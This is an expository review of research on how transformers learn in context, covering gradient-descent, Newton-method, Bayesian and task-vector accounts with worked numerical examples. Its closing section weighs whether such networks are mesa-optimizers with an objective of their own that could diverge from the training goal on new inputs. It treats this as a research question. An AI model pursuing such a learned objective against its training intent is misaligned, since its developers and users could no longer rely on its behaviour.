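The trained layer and a step of gradient descent had the same loss, and their predictions and sensitivity to changes in the test input agreed almost perfectly. On inputs from a wider range than in training, both losses rose steeply and by the same amount, as one would expect if the layer holds a fixed learning rate tuned to the training range. Both quickly diverged when applied repeatedly. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled each update by 0.75, both steadily lowered the loss for 50 steps, although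 outer training had applied the layer only once per prompt.

The trained weights also resemble the constructed ones. The output of such a layer depends on its weights only through two matrix products, and after one overall rescaling, the trained and constructed products look the same by eye. A layer whose weights are the average of the trained and constructed weights has the same loss as either.

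When outer training cycled through a fixed set of 128 tasks, the layer did not come to match gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 tasks the match was almost perfect. With some random starting points, a single head made almost no progress for a long time, and then its loss dropped suddenly to that of gradient descent. Using two heads prevented this delay.

### Where the match loosens

Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent. A network that applied one trained linear attention layer twice reached a lower loss than two gradient steps with tuned learning rates. Its behavior matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

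$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{T})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ holds the prompt's inputs as columns and $\gamma$ is a single adjustable number. The same attention head can do this if its value also copies the input and $P$ scales that copy by $-\gamma$.

GD++ probably helps because inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent needs a learning rate small enough for the direction with the most variation, so it makes slow progress along the rest. The transformation changes the variation in each direction from $\lambda$, an eigenvalue of $XX^T$, to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large values far more than small ones. With 25 examples per prompt, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 over 10,000 tasks, a factor of 80. The trained network had a $\gamma$ of 0.099, which compresses this range to roughly 0.095 to 1.5, a factor of 16.

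For a network with five separately trained layers, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten parameters in total, to match the network almost perfectly. But at this depth, averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, so the evidence is more about what the network computes than how its weights are arranged. The agreement also weakened on inputs far outside the training range.

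Standard transformers use softmax, and a single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. When its scores are small, softmax behaves roughly like linear attention plus an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract the constant, and the trained two-headed layers did contain nearly opposite entries that cancelled. These layers came much closer to gradient descent, but matching its loss remained difficult. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector and is standard in transformers, also reduced accuracy. Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that these drops in performance become negligible in large networks, but they did not test this.

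A feed-forward network (MLP) extends the method to nonlinear functions. If the MLP first turns each input $x$ into a new list of numbers $m(x)$, the attention layer can take its gradient step on $Wm(x)$ instead of $Wx$. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random height and phase, with ten points from each wave in the prompt. A trained MLP followed by attention produced nearly the same curves as a trained MLP whose output layer took one explicit gradient step.

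Ordinary prompts put an input and its answer in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues did the same, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer became highly sensitive to the neighboring token just before the loss fell, which suggests that the first layer copies each answer next to its input and the second carries out the gradient step. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

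### Learners adapted to the data

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for one linear attention layer the gradient step is the best possible solution. They assume noiseless linear regression, with inputs from a normal distribution whose variance in direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$ and hidden weights from a standard normal distribution. The layer with the lowest average loss then carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning gradient descent with a separate step size for each direction. With $n$ examples, the step size in direction $i$ is

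$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers with variances 4 and 1. With ten examples, the best step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. With very many examples, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The sum in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples, much as a statistician would regularize a fit to a small sample. The step sizes are part of the layer's weights, so outer training stores how inputs usually vary and how many examples to expect, while the function itself still has to come from the prompt.

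Training can reach this optimum too: *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proved that gradient descent on a single layer converges to it.

Ahn and colleagues prove weaker results for deeper networks. They fix many entries of the weight matrices at zero and mostly locate critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. Training could stop at such a point even if the loss is lower elsewhere, and they prove that there can be several such points. At the points they describe, each layer takes a gradient step preconditioned by the inverse of the inputs' covariance (the table of how the input numbers vary together). With a slightly looser restriction on the weights, and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the algorithm is exactly GD++.

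Their experiments suggest that training finds these points. Three-layer linear networks, trained on inputs of five numbers with uneven variances, ended with a loss near zero and with step matrices proportional to the inverse covariance, rather than the uniform step size of plain gradient descent.

### A faster algorithm than gradient descent

A preconditioner stored in the weights can only suit the typical prompt. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that full transformers adapt to the individual prompt, using a method that converges much faster than gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style softmax transformer, using the set-up of Garg and colleagues with inputs of 20 numbers and up to 40 examples. To see what the network had computed by each layer, they froze it and trained a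 new output layer on top of each layer in turn.

They compared the resulting predictions with iterative Newton's method. Least squares has an exact solution that requires inverting the matrix $S = X^TX$, where the rows of $X$ are now the inputs. Newton's method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k$$

and multiplies the result by $X^Ty$ to get the weights.

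For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, $S$ is 1 + 4 = 5, so its inverse is 0.2, and $X^Ty$ is 10. From a starting estimate of 0.1 for the inverse, Newton's method gives 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. With these four estimates, the predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent with the learning rate used earlier needs eight steps to reach 5.98. Each round of Newton's method squares the remaining relative error (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256), so the equivalent number of gradient steps doubles.

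Between the transformer's third and ninth layers, each layer advanced the predictions by roughly three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match these layers grew exponentially with depth. The strongest test used inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with new random directions for every prompt, so no stored preconditioner could help. The transformer's predictions stayed close to those of 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match them.

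Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can compute $k$ Newton iterations exactly. Their construction can't be the mechanism that training found, because it performs one iteration per layer and the trained network managed about three. It also uses a different activation function from softmax and lets tokens attend to later ones. The evidence for Newton's method is that its outputs are similar to the transformer's. But BFGS, another second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope), tracked the layers in the same linear way. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

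Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than it seems, because GD++ also corrects for curvature. Its input transformation resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse matrix. Fu and colleagues mention a later result in which a variant of gradient descent approximated the inverse implicitly and converged at second-order speed. Both groups found that plain gradient descent is too slow to describe what a trained network with several layers does.

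### Learning from next-token prediction

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the prompts as examples with answers and trained models on that format. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. The sequences came from simulated systems in which each state is a list of numbers that determines the next state. In the simplest case, the next state is the current state multiplied by a fixed matrix.

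They hypothesized that the network fits a model $\Phi$ of the current sequence by reducing an inner loss, the error that an in-context learner's updates reduce on the data in the prompt:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\frac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. Each state serves as the answer for the one before it, so the sequence supplies its own examples. (Their name for this process is mesa-optimization, and whether the name fits is a separate question.)

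If the tokens already hold pairs of neighboring states, one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss at every position at once. A single trained layer did this almost exactly, and it matched the theory perfectly once the theory included learned initial weights as well as a learned learning rate.

Standard seven-layer transformers received one state per token and had to form the pairs themselves. A linear decoder could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but not earlier states. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, which makes several past observations useful for prediction, the decoder could recover four of them.

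Later layers both moved the predictions closer to the next state and transformed the inputs to even out their variation, as GD++ does. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an explicit algorithm of this kind, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer.

Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence against the main competing explanation, retrieval, in which the network finds the most similar earlier state and copies what followed it. Retrieval needs softmax to single out one match sharply, but they found that replacing any layer after the first with a linear approximation barely changed the loss, as long as the states had enough dimensions. In these networks, only the first layer, which pairs up the tokens, relied on the softmax.

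They also gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, which the networks had not been trained on. The error rose briefly, then fell as examples accumulated. A network that pairs every two neighboring tokens will form some false pairs. Given the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 for the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, it also forms the pair 2 → 2. Ordinary least squares had a similar error curve when given the same false pairs. The proposed mechanism is more credible because it also explains the initial rise in error.

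*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines when training on such sequences provably leads to gradient descent. The model is one linear attention layer, trained in infinitely small steps from a convenient starting point. In the sequences, each coordinate of the state keeps its size and changes only its phase. If the coordinates of the first state are independent random numbers with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to one gradient step on the inner loss.

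The resulting learner can still be poor. When the first state comes from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence, again because there is a single learning rate. In a long sequence, the step multiplies the right answer for a coordinate of size $x$ by $x^2/5\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The prediction is a fifth of the true value for a coordinate of size $\sigma$, and correct for one about 2.2 times larger. Outer training favors the larger coordinates because they count most in the squared error. If the nonzero coordinate always has the same size, the layer predicts correctly.

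The result also depends on how the sequences start. Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts from the same state, a list of ones, training does not lead to plain gradient descent. In their simulations, it led to something like preconditioned gradient descent.

### Softmax and labels

Language models choose among discrete tokens and use softmax attention, so regression with linear attention resembles them only loosely. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied one attention layer that classifies points using labeled examples in the prompt, with classes that change from prompt to prompt. They proved that linear attention can carry out a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, if the step starts from zero weights.

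A softmax layer can take a similar step, using a kernel (a measure of similarity between two points) instead of the dot product. If all inputs have length one, the exponential inside softmax is proportional to a standard kernel that decreases with the distance between points. Softmax then divides by the sum of the exponentials. This division acts as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt, and is lower when many examples lie close to the test point. In experiments, trained layers of both kinds behaved like the constructions. Softmax did better on the harder tasks, and both the kernel and the adaptive rate contributed to its advantage.

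A single step of gradient descent from zero weights is also a form of kernel smoothing, which statisticians have used since 1964. In the example with the test input 3, the first prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), a sum of the known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the test input. A one-layer network that takes such a step can therefore be described equally well as averaging answers by similarity, and no experiment on that layer alone can favor one description over the other. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that smoothing can't describe several layers, because each layer works on the errors left by the one before. So the evidence for an iterative learner has to come from deeper networks, where the match with plain gradient descent is weakest.

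## Whether large language models learn in context this way

The networks in the previous section learned from prompts made of numbers, and most of them had trained on nothing else. Language models instead acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that gradient descent explains this case too, because a GPT model that reads solved examples in a prompt implicitly fine-tunes itself on them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on examples of one task. Later evidence has mostly been against the claim in that form, and researchers have proposed several other explanations.

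### Attention as a weight update

The derivation starts from attention without the softmax. A head's output for a query $q$ is then a plain sum over tokens, which Dai and colleagues split in two:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{question}} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)\;+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)\;=\;(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} v_i k_i^{T}$$

The first sum, $W_0q$, is what the head would output if the prompt had no examples. The second sum has the same effect as adding $\Delta W$ to $W_0$. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to its weights, each the product of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values of the example tokens "meta-gradients", which the model computes in its forward pass.

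They tested the idea on two language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification tasks, with up to 32 examples in the prompt. For comparison they fine-tuned each model on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. The smaller model's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | No examples | After fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt |
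|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST2) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST5) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Film reviews, another set (MR) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| Whether a text implies a statement (CB) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

Of the answers that the models got wrong without examples and fine-tuning corrected, putting the examples in the prompt also corrected 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Dai and colleagues compared how the two methods shift the output of every attention layer. The cosine between two shifts is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, against about 0 for random shifts. The two methods also ranked the example tokens somewhat alike, with a rank correlation of about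 0.2.

A further test used momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent that averages past gradients. If attention is a kind of gradient descent, momentum might improve it too. Dai and colleagues added a running average of past values to the attention output of a model with 350 million parameters, and its average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added term also favors recent tokens, which they note earlier work had already found helpful in language models, so the gain may have come from that instead of a similarity to gradient descent.

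### Objections to the equivalence

The algebra is partly true by definition, since it works for any linear attention head, even one with random weights. For $\Delta W$ to be a gradient step in an informative sense, the values have to be errors on some loss that the step reduces. The values in von Oswald and colleagues' construction were such errors, because the value matrix subtracted each answer from the current prediction. Dai and colleagues specify no such loss. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training* that any sequence of weight changes counts as gradient descent on some loss. If a weight goes from 2 to 5, for example, the loss $-3w$ has a slope of −3, so one step with a learning rate of 1 produces that change. Some of the similarities that Dai and colleagues list, such as the same examples in the same order, also follow from how they set up the fine-tuning.

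The remaining evidence is the measurements, which support the claim only modestly. The cosine between the two updates was 0.2, whereas identical updates would have a cosine of 1. Any two changes that make a model better at the same task may well be somewhat similar, whatever produced them. The accuracies also weaken the claim, since examples in the prompt raised accuracy on SST2 by 22 points and fine-tuning raised it by 3. Part of this gap may come from Dai and colleagues' choice of examples, because they tried seven random seeds and kept the one that worked best in the prompt.

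Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model and added an untrained copy of the network as a control. An untrained network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows has another cause. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.09 over five tasks for both the trained and the untrained model. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, the trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks, and its average was 0.22 against 0.15. So some of the similarity in attention scores may come from training, but not the cosine similarity that Dai and colleagues stressed.

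Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the cosine calculation of Dai and colleagues, who rescaled every layer output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. The starting vector then no longer cancels out, which makes unrelated shifts look alike. Two random shifts, each about 1.7 times as long as the starting vector, have a cosine of 0.25, which is higher than either model's average. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

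There is also a structural mismatch, which Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. In a forward pass, the output of the fifth layer depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the update to the fifth layer also depends on the later layers, because the gradient passes back through them. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of fine-tuning that avoids this problem by computing a prediction and a loss after every layer and updating each layer only on its own loss. The cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but they call the result mixed, partly because the variant makes larger updates, which could raise the scores by themselves.

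### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) made a simpler argument in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Ordinary gradient descent averages the errors on all examples before it takes a step, so the order of the examples can't matter. If in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, order can't affect it either. But when they gave LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, eight examples from the news-topic task in ten different orders, its output probabilities clearly depended on the order.

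Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did, and then their order affects the result too. For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$, with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, and trains on the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, which no single weight fits. One step on each example gives a weight of 2.08 in this order and 2.0 in the reverse order. A single step on the average of the two gradients gives 1.2 in either order.

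The reply shows that the argument from order is not a proof. But Shen and colleagues also tested two methods that take examples in sequence, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was significantly more sensitive to order than either. This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because the sensitivity of sequential methods depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.02, the two weights in the example differ by less than 0.001. Still, nobody who defends the equivalence has shown a sequential method that varies with order in the way the language model does.

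Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples it had been given in prompts, using one to eight examples from four tasks. Prompting was usually more accurate, and the two methods favored different tokens. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in a different order than between either prompt and the fine-tuned model. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Prompting probably works with so few examples because the model draws heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

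One of their other arguments, based on sparsity, is weaker. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed are mostly zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But a network can store inputs and answers along any directions in its vectors, and for most choices of directions the same computation needs matrices with few zeros.

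Much of the dispute comes from using "gradient descent" for two different claims. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the language model's own weights, with a gradient that runs through the whole network. Von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a small function, usually linear, which the network fits to the prompt. The evidence from Shen's and Deutch's groups counts strongly against the first claim but bears less on the second. Shen and colleagues tried to test the second by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, but they say they couldn't search everywhere a small inner model might be.

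### Inference over stored tasks

A rival account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which starts with probabilities for several hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept as it reads, and a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference:

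$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the concept the user has in mind, and each example is ten times as likely under this concept as under the alternatives. Three examples multiply the odds by 1,000, which raises the probability to about 91%. The answer then comes almost entirely from that concept.

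However, a prompt doesn't read like an ordinary document, because after "German" it goes on to another person's name, where a biography would go on to an occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still converges on the right concept if each example carries enough evidence to outweigh these unnatural transitions. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests its explanation on artificial text generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training. It also failed after training on random transitions, even though the model had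 then seen every possible pair of neighboring tokens. LSTMs, which have no attention, reached 95.8% accuracy in one setting where the best transformer reached 84.7%. So in-context learning doesn't require attention, or gradient steps performed by attention.

The order of examples is also a difficulty for this account. A Bayesian learner that treats examples as interchangeable must satisfy the martingale property, meaning that its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistical prediction, reports work that found violations of this property in large language models. But Xie and colleagues' version of the account doesn't treat examples as interchangeable, because order matters in ordinary text. The accuracy of their small transformers varied by 10 to 40% across orderings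 of the same four examples.

### Copying heads and task vectors

Olsson and co-authors (2022) looked for the parts of a transformer responsible for in-context learning and, in Dai and colleagues' summary, credited it to "induction heads". Each induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. If the prompt is "blick 7, dax 3, blick", the induction head at the last "blick" attends to the earlier token marked "blick", which is 7, and predicts 7. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks also needed to mark each token with the one before it when an input and its answer came as separate tokens.

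Some induction heads respond to abstract patterns as well as exact repeats, so they are useful for more than copying. Copying alone can't solve 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →, because 6 doesn't appear in the prompt. Induction heads are probably part of several kinds of in-context learning.

According to Dherin and colleagues, Hendel and co-authors (2023) found that a transformer condenses the examples in its prompt into one vector that encodes their rule. Adding this "task vector" to the network's internal state while it processes a new input, with no examples in the prompt, produces much the same outputs as the examples would. Todd and co-authors (2023) found similar "function vectors" in the outputs of particular attention heads, and these made the model perform the task even in unfamiliar contexts.

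This is better evidence than a cosine of 0.2, because the researchers changed something inside the network and its behavior changed as a result. It suggests that some layers work out the task and others carry it out. It doesn't show how the network arrives at the vector, which could be a label for a stored ability, such as translating from French, or could hold a number estimated from the prompt, such as the slope of a line.

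Dherin and colleagues offer a theory that covers any prompt. They prove that removing the examples from the prompt and changing the weights of the MLP that follows attention in each layer by the right amount gives exactly the same output. In the simplest version, with one number instead of vectors, suppose that the MLP's weight is 3 and the attention output is 2 without the examples and 2.5 with them. The MLP then computes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. It would compute the same without examples if its weight were 3.75, since 3.75 × 2 = 7.5. The general formula is

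$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

where $a$ is the attention output without the examples and $\delta$ is the change that the examples make. No computer performs this update. Dherin and colleagues call it implicit for that reason.

The update also differs for every token the model processes. If the examples lower another token's attention output from 4 to 3, the weight would have to fall to 2.25. By contrast, a fine-tuned model has one new set of weights for all inputs. However, Dherin and colleagues found that a single compromise update, fitted to up to 100 inputs, came close to the full prompt's effect in a small network trained on linear regression. In the same kind of task, the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as those of explicit fine-tuning.

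Dherin and colleagues note that the theorem holds even for untrained networks, so it can't explain why trained networks learn well. It describes how the context can have the same effect as a weight update while the weights stay fixed. Finding out which procedure produces a useful update takes experiments, and theirs are on regression, not on language models.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a network ends up with one strategy rather than another. They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks drawn at random from a larger family, and compared the networks with two ideal Bayesian learners. The "memorizing" learner assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, while the "generalizing" learner assumes that it could come from any task in the family.

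One of their three settings uses urns of colored balls, where the network sees some draws and predicts the next. Suppose there are only two colors and training used two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing learner gives the first urn a probability of 92% and predicts red with a probability of 0.84. The generalizing learner, which starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely, predicts (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the balls instead come from a new urn with 60% red, the generalizing learner's prediction approaches 0.6 with enough draws, while the memorizing learner settles on the nearer of its two urns and keeps predicting 0.9.

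With few training tasks, the trained transformers behaved like the memorizing learner, and with many, like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers they first generalized and then, with more training, switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks but is more complex, because the network has to store every task. Generalizing is simpler and dominates early in training, but the difference in loss adds up until memorizing takes over. They model a network's predictions as an average of the two learners, weighted by each one's loss and complexity. With three adjustable numbers, this model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights. The time before a network switches to memorizing also grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

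*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar loss of in-context learning in long training runs, on a task that a network can solve from either its prompt or its weights. The networks ended up using a mixture of the two strategies. A network that learns in context may therefore lose that ability with further training, even though its architecture stays the same.

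These accounts can be compatible, because the two Bayesian learners describe what a network predicts, while gradient steps, Newton's method and copying heads describe how it might compute that prediction. For linear regression, the generalizing learner is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. A network could approximate it with any of several iterative methods.

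### Locating a task or learning a new one

Most of this evidence bears on the distinction between task location and learning. Xie and colleagues' example is a case of location:

Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was

The prompt contains nothing about Curie's nationality. "Polish" has to come from training, and the first two sentences only indicate which fact about her the user wants. A prompt that calls for learning might be:

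(1, 0) → 3.7, (0, 1) → −1.2, (2, 1) → 6.2, (1, 2) →

The rule is 3.7 times the first number minus 1.2 times the second, so the answer is 1.3. Training may have taught the model that rules of this form are common, but the values 3.7 and −1.2 have to come from the prompt.

Picking a stored task and estimating unknown quantities differ in degree. Picking one of a thousand stored tasks takes about ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Once the examples have provided those bits, more examples add nothing, whereas estimates of unknown quantities can keep improving with every example.

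A system that only locates tasks is more tightly bound by its training data than a learner is. Its behavior on any prompt is one of its stored behaviors or a blend of them, so somebody who knew all the training tasks could say in advance what it might do. No amount of evidence gets it to the right answer for the urn with 60% red balls, because that answer isn't on its list. A learner can arrive at functions that nobody put into the training data, but training still limits which rules it can learn. For example, a network that fits only straight lines will fit one even to points on a circle.

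Experiments with false labels can help distinguish learning a task from the examples from locating one the model already knows. If the examples only indicate the task, wrong labels should do little harm. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Min and co-authors replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that performance barely fell, which favors location. They also cite later work by Wei and co-authors, who found that the result depends on model size and that larger models do begin to learn from switched labels. If a prompt labels every good review "negative" and a model does the same, the examples have overridden what the model learned in training. But switching two familiar labels doesn't require much learning, and a model might have a stored ability to reverse an answer.

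### A learner without gradient descent

These tests contradict the claim that a language model fine-tunes its own weights by gradient descent as it reads a prompt. It is still an open question whether its layers improve a small internal model of the task, as they do in regression networks. The experiments described here did not find such an internal model in a language model, but they could not rule one out.

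There is better evidence for the weaker claim that transformers can learn a general learning procedure, which need not be gradient descent. Small transformers trained on enough different tasks learn to estimate functions and mixtures that were not in their training data. The evidence that language models do this is weaker. Much of what they do with examples looks like identifying a task they already learned in training, and the strongest sign that they do more is how larger models respond when the examples' labels are switched. The main comparisons with gradient descent used models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3. If the ability to learn from switched labels grows with size, those comparisons probably underestimate how much the largest models learn from a prompt, but they are not evidence that the largest models learn by gradient descent.

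## Whether an in-context learner is an optimizer with an objective of its own

The strongest evidence for a learning algorithm inside a transformer comes from small transformers trained on regression, so they are the best place to ask whether such a learner has an objective. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that they fit models by gradient descent during a forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term, defined it more strictly.

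### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The options may be outputs, plans, strategies or something similar. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible weights, and planning programs because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it runs no procedure.

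A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so below instead of above.) Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between options. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is one that training settled on because it happened to score well on the training data. On unfamiliar inputs the two objectives can favor different behavior, and the model then follows the mesa-objective. The worry is that a capable model could competently do the wrong thing.

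VeLO is a learned optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. Its designers trained it to optimize, whereas Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" only for models that learn to optimize because it helps with their training task. The regression transformers are borderline. Their designers trained them only to predict, but drew a new function for each prompt, so the models could hardly predict well without fitting a function. The networks trained only to predict the next state of a simulated system fit the definition better.

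### The regression network against the definition

The regression network easily meets the requirement that the procedure be internal, because all the updates happen in its activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass.

It is harder to say whether the network searches. Given 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →, a stack of linear attention layers moves through the weights 1, 1.5 and 1.75 toward 2. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as search because they move through possible weights, so it seems consistent to count the same steps inside a network. But the number of layers fixes the number of steps, and a one-layer network takes a single step from a fixed starting point. That step is also a similarity-weighted average of the known answers, which few people would call a search. A network could also compute the exact least-squares answer directly, without visiting any candidate weights,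 and it would predict better than the one that takes gradient steps.

As for finding options that score high, the inner loss in the example falls from 5 to 1.25 and then 0.31, but the network never computes these numbers. Each layer moves the prediction by an amount that usually lowers the loss, and no later layer checks whether it did. With a learning rate of 0.4, the step on the examples 2 → 4 and 4 → 8 overshoots and raises the loss from 20 to 180, and the network still predicts from the resulting weight. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate doesn't check the loss either, so if this disqualified the network, it would disqualify gradient descent too.

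The network comes least close to meeting the requirement of an explicitly represented objective. No activation holds the value of the loss, and no part of the network holds a separate description of it. Squared error is involved only because each example's token passes on its error, which is proportional to the slope of the squared error. Researchers can derive the objective from this arithmetic.

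But this requirement may be too strict. Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as mesa-optimizers, though nobody has found where in a brain an objective is represented. They concede in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the same work, that "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes a given model hard to classify. They also assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, while granting that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Mikulik, one of the co-authors, later recommended another of his posts as a complement to the 2019 work, partly because it puts less weight on the mechanism of optimization (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*).

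### The debate over the 2022 result

The result of von Oswald and colleagues first circulated in 2022 and caused some excitement among people who had been arguing about mesa-optimizers without an example to study. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes its author's reaction after skimming the introduction and results as "finally the mesa-optimizer people have something to poke at", though the post goes on to conclude that the evidence is unconvincing. In an online discussion of the von Oswald paper, the commenter davidad described the headline as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

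Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the network doesn't meet the definition because it represents no objective. He distinguished programs that can work out the derivative of any function they are given from programs that compute one particular formula, which happens to be the derivative of something. The regression network is the second kind, because it contains the update for squared error and nothing that could work out the update for another loss. So on nostalgebraist's account, the network implements gradient descent on squared error as one fixed procedure, rather than implementing gradient descent in general and applying it to squared error.

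Without a requirement like this, every program would count as an optimizer, because for any program one can define a function that is highest when the program behaves exactly as it does, and then say that the program maximizes it. Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same problem and distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioral objective", which an observer would infer from a system's behavior. They remark that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

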